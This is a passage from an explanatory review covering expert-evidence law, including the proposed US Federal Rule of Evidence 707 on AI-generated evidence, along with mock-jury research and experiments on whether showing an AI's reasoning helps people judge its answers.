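Scottish law places the duty to explain more directly on the expert. In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1953), a homeowner blamed cracks in his house on blasting for a new sewer. The city's expert testified that the blasting could not have caused them, and the city argued that the court had to accept this because no other expert had contradicted it. The court rejected that argument. Lord President Cooper, Scotland's senior judge, wrote that experts must supply the "necessary scientific criteria for testing the accuracy of their conclusions", so that a judge or jury can apply those criteria to the facts and form an independent view.

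The appeal court also held that the trial judge should not have relied on passages in one of the expert's sources, a technical pamphlet, because nobody had asked the expert about those passages in the witness box and neither side had been able to question them.

In *Makita v Sprowles* (2001), the New South Wales Court of Appeal adopted the *Davie* principle. A worker who fell on the stairs at her workplace had won damages with the help of an expert who considered the stairs slippery, and the court overturned the award. Justice Dyson Heydon set out a demanding list of what an expert must show: a field of specialised knowledge, the training or experience that gave the expert that knowledge, the facts the expert observed or assumed, proof of those facts, and how that knowledge, applied to the facts, produces the opinion. Without these, a court could not be sure that the opinion came from expertise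 rather than guesswork.

Later judges softened Heydon's approach. In *Sydneywide Distributors v Red Bull* (2002), Justice Catherine Branson of the Federal Court called it a "counsel of perfection", and the court treated some gaps in an expert's reasoning as reasons to give the opinion less weight. In *Dasreef v Hawchar* (2011), the High Court, Australia's highest, held that the wording of the Evidence Act governs whether an opinion is admissible. The expert must still show that the opinion is substantially based on specialised knowledge. How much explanation this requires varies, and a specialist doctor diagnosing a condition within their field may need to say very little. In *Dasreef*, the court held that an expert should not have given a numerical estimate of a stonemason's exposure to silica dust, because he had not shown that his training or experience enabled him to make one.

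Australian courts sometimes accept an expert's credentials in place of a detailed explanation, so *Davie*'s ideal of an independent judgement often cannot be achieved.

If experts hold a range of opinions on a question, English civil procedure requires an expert's report to summarise the range and give reasons for the expert's own view. This requirement bears on Goldman's worry about missing objections. Reports may now also need to cover the expert's use of AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes a judge's instruction that follows a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on civil courts.

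### Proposed Rule 707: machine evidence without an expert

If an American expert uses AI to form an opinion, Rule 702 applies and the other side can question the expert about it. Furman describes a situation without an expert, in which a police employee might run a facial recognition program and testify about the match, having merely "pressed the button" with no idea how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly cover this, so a party might avoid its reliability tests by not calling an expert.

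The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Standing Committee, which oversees the federal rules committees, approved publication in June, and public comment ran from August until 16 February 2026.

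The rule set out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it as testimony. The court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702". The rule exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings in January and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule, and its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the reason: parties should not be able to use AI to bypass safeguards that apply to human experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence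 without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The Justice Department disagreed, predicting in a letter that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist" and arguing that existing rules already apply (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). The American Bar Association also considered the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule's text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

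Other objections concerned the wording. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. AAJ (2026), a trial lawyers' association, doubted that courts would apply the exemption for simple instruments consistently, since a Google Maps result is very different from a reading on a mercury thermometer. A Florida lawyer argued in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that the premise was wrong because AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. That description may be fair, but jurors could still rely on a machine's conclusion as they do on an expert's. One submission in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) called for separate standards for machines in place of "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". But the same AI output would then face different standards depending on whether it was presented with an expert.

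### The revised draft

On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a new version that replaced "machine-generated evidence" with the product of "artificial intelligence" and required reasonable notice to the other side. It also repeated the four conditions of Rule 702 and added that meeting them "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert" who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

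The new wording may still be too broad. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition could easily include Google Maps. The draft also replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

The draft's explanatory note is more useful for thinking about displayed reasoning. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. The committee would thus accept evidence that the system is generally accurate in place of an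 explanation of the individual result.

The note also lists what a judge should consider: whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. A reasoning trace would help with few of these. It might show which facts the system mentioned, but not how often the system is wrong.

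The note acknowledges that evidence which passes these tests may still reach the jury without anyone to cross-examine. The opponent could bring its own expert or show that the system gave a different answer on another occasion, and the judge could warn the jurors. In November 2025 the committee tentatively approved a warning that jurors should not assume output to be reliable, "or unreliable", just because a machine produced it. The May version drops "or unreliable" and so guards only against trusting machines too much. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the group Lawyers for Civil Justice still asks whether a trial can meaningfully test such evidence with no expert to question.

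### Delay, and an alternative

The committee did not send the revised draft out for comment. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, suggested that specialists in AI and law examine it first. Furman's report therefore did not ask the Standing Committee to act on Rule 707 at its June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

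The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary and on a draft rule about deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images produced by AI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) covers warnings about deepfakes from OpenAI and Meta that month. Rule 707's future looks doubtful. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

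The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, and *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces his summary. Bellin agrees with the committee that there is a gap, because no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. This weakens the Justice Department's argument that existing rules are enough, though it does not show how often such testimony occurs. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay, which currently covers only statements by people, to include statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied.

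Furman's report gives a reason to doubt that hearsay law fits AI output. The law's remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin would presumably reply that hearsay law already has exceptions for reliable statements whose speakers never appear, such as routine business records. For now, a judge who wants to exclude the officer's account of ChatGPT's conclusion has to use more general powers, such as Rule 403, which lets a court exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value.

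## Jury research: how laypeople respond to expert explanations

Court rules on expert testimony are based on the assumption that jurors can make good use of an expert's reasoning once the judge and opposing lawyers have tested it. Psychologists examine this assumption mostly with mock trials, in which volunteers read or watch an invented case and give a verdict. Researchers vary one feature of the case at a time, such as the quality of the expert's study or where the expert teaches. If verdicts depend on where the expert teaches but not on the quality of the study, the volunteers are probably judging the witness rather than the reasoning.

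Many of these experiments build on a 1980s theory of persuasion, which holds that people examine an argument closely when they are both motivated and able to. Otherwise they rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. Jurors usually want to reach the right verdict, so if they rely on cues, it is probably because they cannot follow the testimony or cannot judge its quality.

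### Credentials and technical language

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 volunteers from around Princeton, New Jersey, a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, the same chemicals as in *Joiner*. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company. In one version, the biochemist used plain language and said that PCBs caused liver disease in animals. In another, the biochemist spoke of "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology checked that both versions contained equivalent information.

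The researchers also varied the biochemist's credentials. Some jurors heard about degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, and others heard about obscure colleges and far fewer publications. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and spoke technically.

| Biochemist's language | Biochemist's credentials | Jurors siding with the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
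|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Impressive | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Impressive | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

When the language was technical, jurors found the biochemist much more convincing with impressive credentials. When it was plain, they found the biochemist slightly more convincing with modest credentials, but that difference may be due to chance.

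Each group had only 12 to 16 people, so the 91% and 64% in the first two rows correspond to about 11 jurors out of 12 and 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues report this gap as highly significant, but chance alone would produce one at least as large nearly one time in five. The estimates in the last column are much stronger evidence. Relying on credentials can be reasonable, since Goldman treats them as a form of agreement from other experts, but a change from 49% to 96% is very large when the evidence is the same.

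The jurors also answered ten true-or-false questions, nearly all about the testimony, and got about seven right on average. Those who heard jargon did about as well as the others. The test may have been too easy to reveal differences, but the results suggest that people can remember what an expert said and still be unable to judge it.

Koehler, Saks and colleagues (2016), in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, separated three things that might make forensic testimony persuasive: whether anyone had tested the method scientifically, how experienced the examiner was, and how advanced the technology was. In their first experiment, participants read online summaries of about 700 words, in which an examiner matched either a bite mark or a fingerprint to the defendant. Participants rated the evidence stronger when the method had been scientifically tested and when the examiner was more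 experienced. Experience also affected their judgements of guilt, but testing did not.

In the second, more realistic experiment, actual jurors and other eligible adults watched a fingerprint trial on video and deliberated in groups. The examiner's experience still made the evidence seem stronger, but scientific testing no longer did. The sophistication of the technology made no difference in either experiment.

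This result is worrying because the jurors responded to the weaker of two signs of accuracy. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* quotes the researchers as saying that experience and credentials predict accuracy poorly. It also quotes their caution that they varied the examiner's training, past cases and court appearances all at once, so nobody can tell which of these impressed the jurors. In *Study of Juror Judgments*, Martin and Moore (2018) report that in video experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer, one of Koehler's co-authors, an examiner's experience influenced jurors' views of the evidence but did not seem to change their verdicts.

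### Noticing a flawed study

In a 2009 experiment, the psychologists Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez tested whether jurors notice when an expert relies on bad research. Their mock trial concerned sexual harassment at work, and the expert had studied whether sexualised advertisements change how men treat women. In the sound version of the study, some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw neutral ones. A woman who did not know which kind each man had seen then interviewed them all.

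Each of the other versions had one flaw. In the first, every man saw the sexualised advertisements, so the study had no control group. In the second, one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so any difference might have come from the interviewers (a confound). In the third, the interviewer knew what each man had seen, so her expectations might have influenced the results.

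Jurors rated a flawed study as worse than the sound one only when it had no control group. They did not notice the other two flaws, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts. A later experiment with 223 Californians found the same pattern in a child abuse case. It also varied whether a journal had published the expert's study, which jurors might take as a sign of quality. When the control group was missing, publication raised ratings of the defendant's guilt, even though the expert was testifying for the defence. This is hard to explain if jurors simply assumed that published studies are reliable.

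Kovera's review of thirty years of this research, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise. This is somewhat more negative than the 2009 results. It may be fairer to say that people sometimes notice a missing comparison, perhaps because "compared with what?" is an everyday question, but miss problems that only someone who runs experiments would think of. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* also cites earlier research suggesting that jurors can tell weak evidence from the evidence-based kind.

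Judges and lawyers do not seem much better at telling sound studies from flawed ones. In 2000, Kovera and McAuliff gave judges similar materials and asked whether they would admit the expert. When the study was sound, 17% said they would. When it was flawed, 11% would have admitted the expert if there was no control group, 17% if there was a confound and 24% if the interviewer knew too much, an average of about 17%. In the terms used earlier for AI answers, the judges had low acceptance rates but almost no discrimination.

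When Kovera and her colleagues asked lawyers about the same expert, 95% said they would try to have the testimony excluded, whatever the quality of the study. The lawyers rarely planned to ask about flaws in the research design, and they questioned the sound study's design as often as the designs of the flawed studies, so jurors cannot learn from their questions which steps are weak.

Judges can feel confident that they follow expert testimony without understanding the concepts needed to evaluate it. In one survey, nearly 80% of judges said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them. In another, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether evidence could prove a theory wrong), and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Both are among the factors that *Daubert* asks judges to consider.

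### Irrelevant neuroscience

Good and bad explanations of a finding can use the same scientific vocabulary. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues tested how much the vocabulary alone affects people's judgment of an explanation. They gave people short accounts of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or one that merely restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions, which added nothing to the logic.

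People without training in neuroscience could tell good explanations from bad ones fairly well when the explanations didn't mention the brain. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to them, especially the bad ones, so they were less able to tell the two apart. Students taking a neuroscience course were also susceptible, but experts were not.

Later experiments by Weisberg's group and others have found the effect again, at least as a general preference for explanations that mention the brain. In 2016, Weisberg, Emily Hopkins and Jordan Taylor found that people also prefer explanations in other sciences that include irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

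The evidence that brain images make explanations more persuasive is weaker. The Jury Expert's *Soft vs Hard Psychological Science in the Courtroom* (2015) cites a 2008 paper that attributed part of the appeal of neuroscience to brain images, but also a 2011 study in which Schweitzer, Saks and others found that images had no effect beyond that of a verbal description of the neuroscience. The article describes an older experiment in which identical testimony in an insanity case was less convincing when it came from a psychologist than from a psychiatrist.

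These experiments measured how satisfying people found an explanation. The readers did not have to reach a verdict and had no reason to check anything. Still, their situation was close to that of someone reading a chatbot's reasoning. Citing an enzyme pathway in a trace that recommends a supplement may make the reasoning seem better, even if the pathway does nothing to support the advice.

### Error rates and track records

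A court can also tell jurors how often a method gives wrong results, which they may find easier to use than an account of how it works. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) had 897 people read about a shop robbery in which the only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was either a fingerprint or a voice comparison, a much less familiar technique. The expert either declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio, here how much more probable the similarity would be if the print or voice were the defendant's than if it were someone else's. Some participants also learned the method's error rate from the judge's instructions.

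The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with a fingerprint than with a voice comparison. For fingerprints, learning the error rate cut those odds by about two-thirds. In a group that would otherwise have split evenly, the share voting guilty would fall from 50% to 24%. Error rates had no clear effect for voice comparison. They also made no difference when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio instead of declaring a match, according to a 2020 summary by CSAFE, a US research centre on forensic statistics. Jurors may already have been cautious in those cases, and so learned less from the error rate.

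In another of Schweitzer's video experiments, which Martin and Moore describe, the examiner conceded that the analysis might contain errors. Jurors then found bite-mark evidence less valuable but fingerprint analysis more credible. Schweitzer suspects that their existing opinions of the two methods explain the difference. Admitting possible error could therefore increase trust in a source that people already respect, so a standing notice such as "this assistant can make mistakes" may not have the same effect as an actual error rate.

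Goldman's preferred evidence, an expert's track record, does seem to influence jurors when they know it. Duke Center for Science and Justice's *New CSAFE Study Shows Juror Appraisals of Forensic Evidence* describes an experiment on blind proficiency tests, in which examiners do not know that a case is a test. Examiners who had made errors were less persuasive, and those with high scores were more persuasive than those with unknown scores. High scores also partly protected examiners in cross-examination. In related research, jurors who knew nothing about an examiner's proficiency gave the testimony about as much weight as if the examiner were highly proficient, so experts seem to benefit when jurors are not told their track record.

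These results are relevant to machine evidence, for which the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) now prepares federal judges. Jurors can apparently make some use of the kind of validation figures that courts would often accept under the latest draft of Rule 707. But CSAFE warns that jurors may distrust a new technique even when it is more reliable than the old one, so they might give less weight to an accurate voice-matching program than to a mediocre fingerprint examiner.

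### Which safeguards make jurors more discerning

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and the judge's instructions to protect jurors from bad science that the judge admits. These safeguards could make jurors doubt weak testimony more than strong testimony, which psychologists call sensitivity, or make them doubt all expert testimony, which is scepticism. Sensitivity raises d', while scepticism only raises the threshold for believing any expert. Researchers can distinguish the two only if some jurors hear strong testimony and others hear weak testimony.

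A judge's decision to let an expert testify can itself mislead laypeople. In two experiments with students, Schweitzer and Saks found that scientific evidence was more persuasive when a judge had admitted it, apparently because people assumed that the judge had checked it. Psychology Online's *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?* (2009) reports the implication that a decision meant to keep out junk science could increase the influence of whatever junk gets through. The assumption may be unreliable, since some judges have admitted flawed studies as often as sound ones.

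Cross-examination has had mixed results. Kovera reports that questions informed by an understanding of research methods helped jurors recognise a missing control group, but not psychological tests that gave inconsistent results or studies that failed to measure what they were supposed to. In *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*, questions designed to highlight weaknesses in fingerprint evidence had no impact, regardless of how the examiner worded the conclusion.

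In a 2008 study by Lora Levett and Kovera, opposing experts made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert but no better at telling good research from bad, even though an opponent can explain flaws directly. Jurors read versions of a trial transcript in which the quality of the research behind the defence expert's testimony varied. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard testimony, or one who addressed the flaws in the research. Jurors gave more guilty verdicts when there was an opposing expert, whether the defence expert's research was good or bad and whether or not the opponent discussed its methods. Kovera explains that the disagreement led jurors to doubt that the field accepted the research, and then to doubt both experts.

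She describes one exception. In a 2015 experiment with Angela Jones, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the study's flaws and how they undermined its conclusion. Jurors then became more sensitive to quality. As in the bakery example, they could follow a correction they would probably not have found alone, though this is only one experiment.

Results differed in older experiments where experts explained which conditions make eyewitnesses unreliable, such as a poor view of the culprit. A court-appointed expert made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses but no more sensitive to these conditions. An expert hired by the defence made jurors somewhat more sensitive without making them more sceptical. Two opposing experts increased both sensitivity and scepticism. So an opposing expert does not always just make jurors more distrustful, and the effect may depend on whether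 the experts give jurors a rule they can apply to the facts themselves.

Experiments on forensic evidence often show that a rebuttal expert changes verdicts, but most of them cannot separate the two effects. CSAFE describes a study by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett in which 1,716 people considered a robbery case with a fingerprint match. After hearing only the prosecution's expert, 76% voted to convict. The figure was 58% when a defence expert explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective, 38% when the defence expert had compared the prints and found the result inconclusive, and 32% when the expert said that the prints could not be the defendant's.

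A contrary conclusion therefore influenced jurors far more than an explanation of the method's weaknesses. But every group considered the same match, and nothing in the case established whether it was correct. The experiment shows that jurors can become less willing to accept a match, but it doesn't show that they become better at recognising false ones. An experiment with 155 people on invalid hair-comparison testimony has the same problem. A defence expert led to more acquittals, and instructions from the judge made no difference, but all the jurors heard invalid testimony, so a general distrust of forensic science would have produced the same result.

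### What happens when jurors deliberate

Real jurors have advantages over volunteers who fill out a questionnaire, because they see the witnesses, take their time and argue with each other. The best evidence on real juries comes from the Arizona Jury Project, in which Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar and their colleagues were allowed to videotape the deliberations of 50 civil juries. Arizona lets jurors submit questions for witnesses, and jurors used these to ask experts about the basis of their opinions and to check one witness's account against another's. In the jury room they discussed the content of expert testimony and the experts' possible bias, rather than simply deferring to the expert with the best credentials.

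Recordings of real jury deliberations are better evidence of how jurors behave than any mock trial. Jurors may be more careful than usual on camera, but they seem unlikely to be able to keep that up through long deliberations. However, the researchers could not know which verdicts were right, and jurors can discuss the content of an argument and still misjudge it.

In *Individual versus group decision making* (2017), Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene put 192 students into 32 juries of six and played them a mock trial based on the PCB case. One expert relied on a strong study, which had a control group, used realistic doses and was published after peer review. The other relied on a weak study that lacked all three. Half of the juries heard the strong study from the worker's expert and half from the company's, so that sympathy for the worker alone would not make the juries look accurate. The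 researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the strong study.

Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. Half of the juries also heard questions about the flaws in the weak study. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after deliberating.

| Questions to the weak expert | Expert rated | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
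|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, pay and past testimony | Strong | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Credentials, pay and past testimony | Weak | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| The same, plus flaws in the study | Strong | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| The same, plus flaws in the study | Weak | 4.45 | 3.52 |

Before deliberation, students gave the two experts nearly the same average rating, even when they had just heard about the flaws. After deliberation, the students who had heard about the flaws rated the strong expert about one and a half points higher than the weak one, compared with 0.4 points in the other juries. In the better-informed juries, the strong expert's rating rose and the weak expert's fell, so students had become better at telling the two apart rather than less trusting of experts in general. Without questions about the flaws, deliberation seemed to make students who dislike effortful thinking slightly less accurate.

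About 80% of the students' remarks about the experts concerned the substance of their testimony, and only 14% concerned matters such as credentials or pay. Yet only 13 of the 32 juries reached the accurate verdict. About a fifth reached no verdict in the half hour allowed, so roughly as many juries were wrong as right. This should temper the encouraging results from Arizona, since the students often reached the wrong verdict despite paying plenty of attention to the science.

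Juries that made more remarks about the experts' credentials were slightly more likely to reach the accurate verdict, though the statistical evidence for this is thin. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who had already recognised the better study used such remarks to win over jurors who cared less about control groups. The experiment kept the experts' credentials equal, so the remarks contained no information about which expert was right.

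Other results on deliberation are weaker. In the video experiment by Koehler and colleagues, deliberation hardly changed jurors' opinions of the fingerprint evidence. Nearly one in five did change their verdict, almost always from guilty to not guilty, but this may reflect caution about convicting someone more than a better understanding of the science. In one of Schweitzer's experiments, jurors who had deliberated gave more weight to the possibility that other evidence might clear the defendant, so discussion can evidently draw attention to something people had neglected. A person using a chatbot alone has no one to discuss its explanation with, and also lacks the cross-examination that made jurors' discussion useful.

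### Trials without a right answer

Salerno's experiment is unusual because it has a verdict that counts as accurate. Most mock trials can show only that identical evidence led to different verdicts, or that good and bad research led to the same one. Either result shows a failure of judgement somewhere. But if 60% of jurors convict after learning an error rate and 80% convict without it, nobody can say which figure is closer to what the evidence justifies. Even in Salerno's experiment, the strong study might have reached a false conclusion and the weak one a true conclusion by luck.

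The format also affects the results. Koehler and colleagues found that information about scientific testing influenced people who read a short summary, but not people who watched a trial and deliberated. A sentence about testing is hard to miss in a 700-word summary but may get lost among the other testimony in a trial. Studies that use short summaries may therefore overstate how much people respond to information about quality.

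In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, the quality of a study's methods had no effect on judgements of guilt, but the researchers warn against concluding that this quality does not matter in court. Participants read brief online cases in which the research always favoured innocence and there was no competing evidence. They did not deliberate, and their answers had no consequences. A single question about guilt may also not have been sensitive enough to detect small changes.

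Experiments on displayed AI reasoning can avoid jury research's problem of having no known right verdict, because researchers can check the answers to many questions people ask an AI.

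## Experiments comparing people who saw AI reasoning with people who did not

In most experiments on displayed reasoning, researchers choose questions with known answers, show some people an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation, and compare how well the two groups do. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this design in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Advice from an AI made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Palod and colleagues cite the study for its finding that explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

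At that time, an explanation was often just highlighted words. Large language models can now write several paragraphs supporting almost any answer, and researchers have used the same experimental design to test such text. Their results differ, partly because the "reasoning" shown to participants has ranged from a raw trace to a justification written on request.

### Higher trust without higher scores

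Fernandes and colleagues had 559 American adults answer ten LSAT-style questions with an AI chat window beside the questions. One group saw only the AI's answers, and another also saw a summary of its reasoning trace with each answer. Both groups used GPT-5, which was right on five of the ten questions, so differences between their results can't be explained by a different model or different AI accuracy.

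The summaries raised average trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, and people who saw them found the exchange more interesting. But they answered an average of 6.11 questions correctly, compared with 6.18 for people who saw no reasoning. With nearly 190 people in each group, this is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit. Based on the spread of the scores, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) runs from about 0.4 fewer correct answers to 0.2 more.

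Participants greatly overestimated their scores whether or not they saw the AI's reasoning. Those who saw only answers thought they had got 7.92 questions right, and those who saw reasoning summaries thought 8.07. Within each group, people who scored higher gave barely higher estimates. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative. In both groups, it was about six percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This gap measures how well people judged their own answers, which is not quite the same as how well they judged the AI's, but people who could spot the AI's mistakes would presumably have shown a larger gap.

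Fernandes and colleagues suspect that pleasant, fluent text makes people feel that they are doing well. In their statistical model, people who found the exchange more engaging tended to overestimate their scores more, and trust explained little beyond that. This fits the theory of processing fluency. However, people rated engagement and trust at the end of the session, when they also guessed their scores, so thinking they had done well could have made them remember the task as more engaging.

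People who reported planning and checking their thinking more while working with the AI were slightly more overconfident than others, including those who saw no reasoning, so asking users whether they think critically would not solve the problem.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tests whether more persuasive explanations have a stronger effect. Its 320 participants read a short table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only a prediction from GPT-4o. Others also saw GPT-4o's explanation, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

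None of the explanations measurably changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw the prediction alone. The most persuasive style had no clear effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. In an analysis that Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often when they saw explanations, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw persuasive text, though that gap may be due to chance.

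Unlike most chatbot users, these participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. This meant they could start to build the kind of track record that Goldman recommends. But the AI was right around 70% of the time, so in 20 decisions a typical participant saw only about six of its mistakes, probably too few to learn what a convincing wrong explanation looks like. The explanations also gave people little to check. If a model predicts that a student will pass because they study for five hours a week and have never failed a class, it is repeating facts the reader can already see in the table.

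### When the user knows something the AI does not

Users sometimes have information the AI was not given, and it can be a better reason to reject an answer than anything in the explanation. A patient, for example, may have an allergy they forgot to mention. Chen, Gao and Liang studied this situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, an experiment in which 752 people played hiring managers.

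Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, each scored from one to five for education and experience. They first decided alone, then decided again after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google. For the last 20 candidates they also saw a score for personality fit, which counted more than either other score in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this score.

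In one set of past decisions that the researchers gave the AI, two candidates had identical scores for education and experience, but only one got the job. People who knew about personality fit could see how that might happen, but the AI didn't have that score and could only treat the difference as noise.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | Gain in accuracy from the extra score |
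|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups followed the AI less once they knew what it lacked, but the drop was smaller among people who read its reasoning. They agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than people who saw no reasoning, even though the reasoning could not take personality fit into account. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference to how often they agreed.

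Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people rely less on what they know. The higher agreement with the AI supports this, because the researchers designed the task so that people with the extra score would be more accurate than the AI. The last column is harder to interpret because it shows how much each group's accuracy changed from the first 20 candidates to the last 20. Reasoning had already made people modestly more accurate on the first 20, where the AI was more accurate than they were and following it helped. The smaller gain is therefore probably due in part to a better start, and the table does not show that reasoning made people's final decisions three points less accurate.

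Participants also read a rewrite of Gemini's reasoning rather than the raw trace. The researchers had a model turn the reasoning into three reasons supporting the final decision, and told it to make the text read "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". The brief version kept only the first reason. Participants therefore saw a one-sided summary that looked like live thinking. A real trace might have mentioned the two identical candidates with opposite outcomes, and a participant who read about them would have had a good reason to rely on the personality score instead.

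### Why full traces came with lower scores

In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, the 183 people in the third group read full traces. They trusted the AI about as much as those who read summaries, but on average they answered only 5.46 questions correctly and believed they had answered 7.91 correctly. They overestimated their scores by 2.44 questions, while people who saw only answers overestimated theirs by 1.74.

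The long traces may not be why this group performed worse, because it also used a different model, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored equally on the chosen questions, but this matches only their first answers, and participants could send as many further messages as they liked. Someone who challenged a wrong answer from GPT-5 might have received a correction, or at least a clearer discussion of the other options, that gpt-oss-20b would not have produced.

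The order also differed, since only this group read the reasoning before deciding whether to reveal the answer. Fernandes and colleagues meant this to encourage people to think for themselves, and argue that it should, if anything, have improved scores. That is plausible, but a trace often covers several options before reaching an answer, so a reader who has not yet seen the answer could pick one of the discarded options or get lost.

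Participants' comments suggest another explanation. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. Fewer worked out their own answer and then compared it with the AI's (21% versus 29%). About a tenth found the traces a burden, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Anyone who copied every answer would have scored five, so more copying would pull the group's average down towards five. But the groups' descriptions may also differ because the two models behaved differently.

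Palod and colleagues ran a fairer test, using answers from a single model, DeepSeek R1, and varying only how much of its reasoning people saw. People who read the full traces judged 60.4% of answers correctly, and those who read summaries of the same traces judged 56.2% correctly. The groups were much smaller than in the larger experiment, so this does not prove that full traces are better, but it suggests that the low scores in that experiment were not simply due to the length of the text.

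### Do traces persuade people regardless of correctness?

Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects but could rarely solve problems this hard. Each participant judged whether each of eight AI answers was right, and was paid 25 cents per correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were right. Participants could not question the AI, so they were much like a layperson reading a finished answer on a technical subject.

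The researchers conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their own figures do not support this conclusion well. In the table, the first two columns of figures show the acceptance rates they report, and the last shows d' calculated from those rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
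|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
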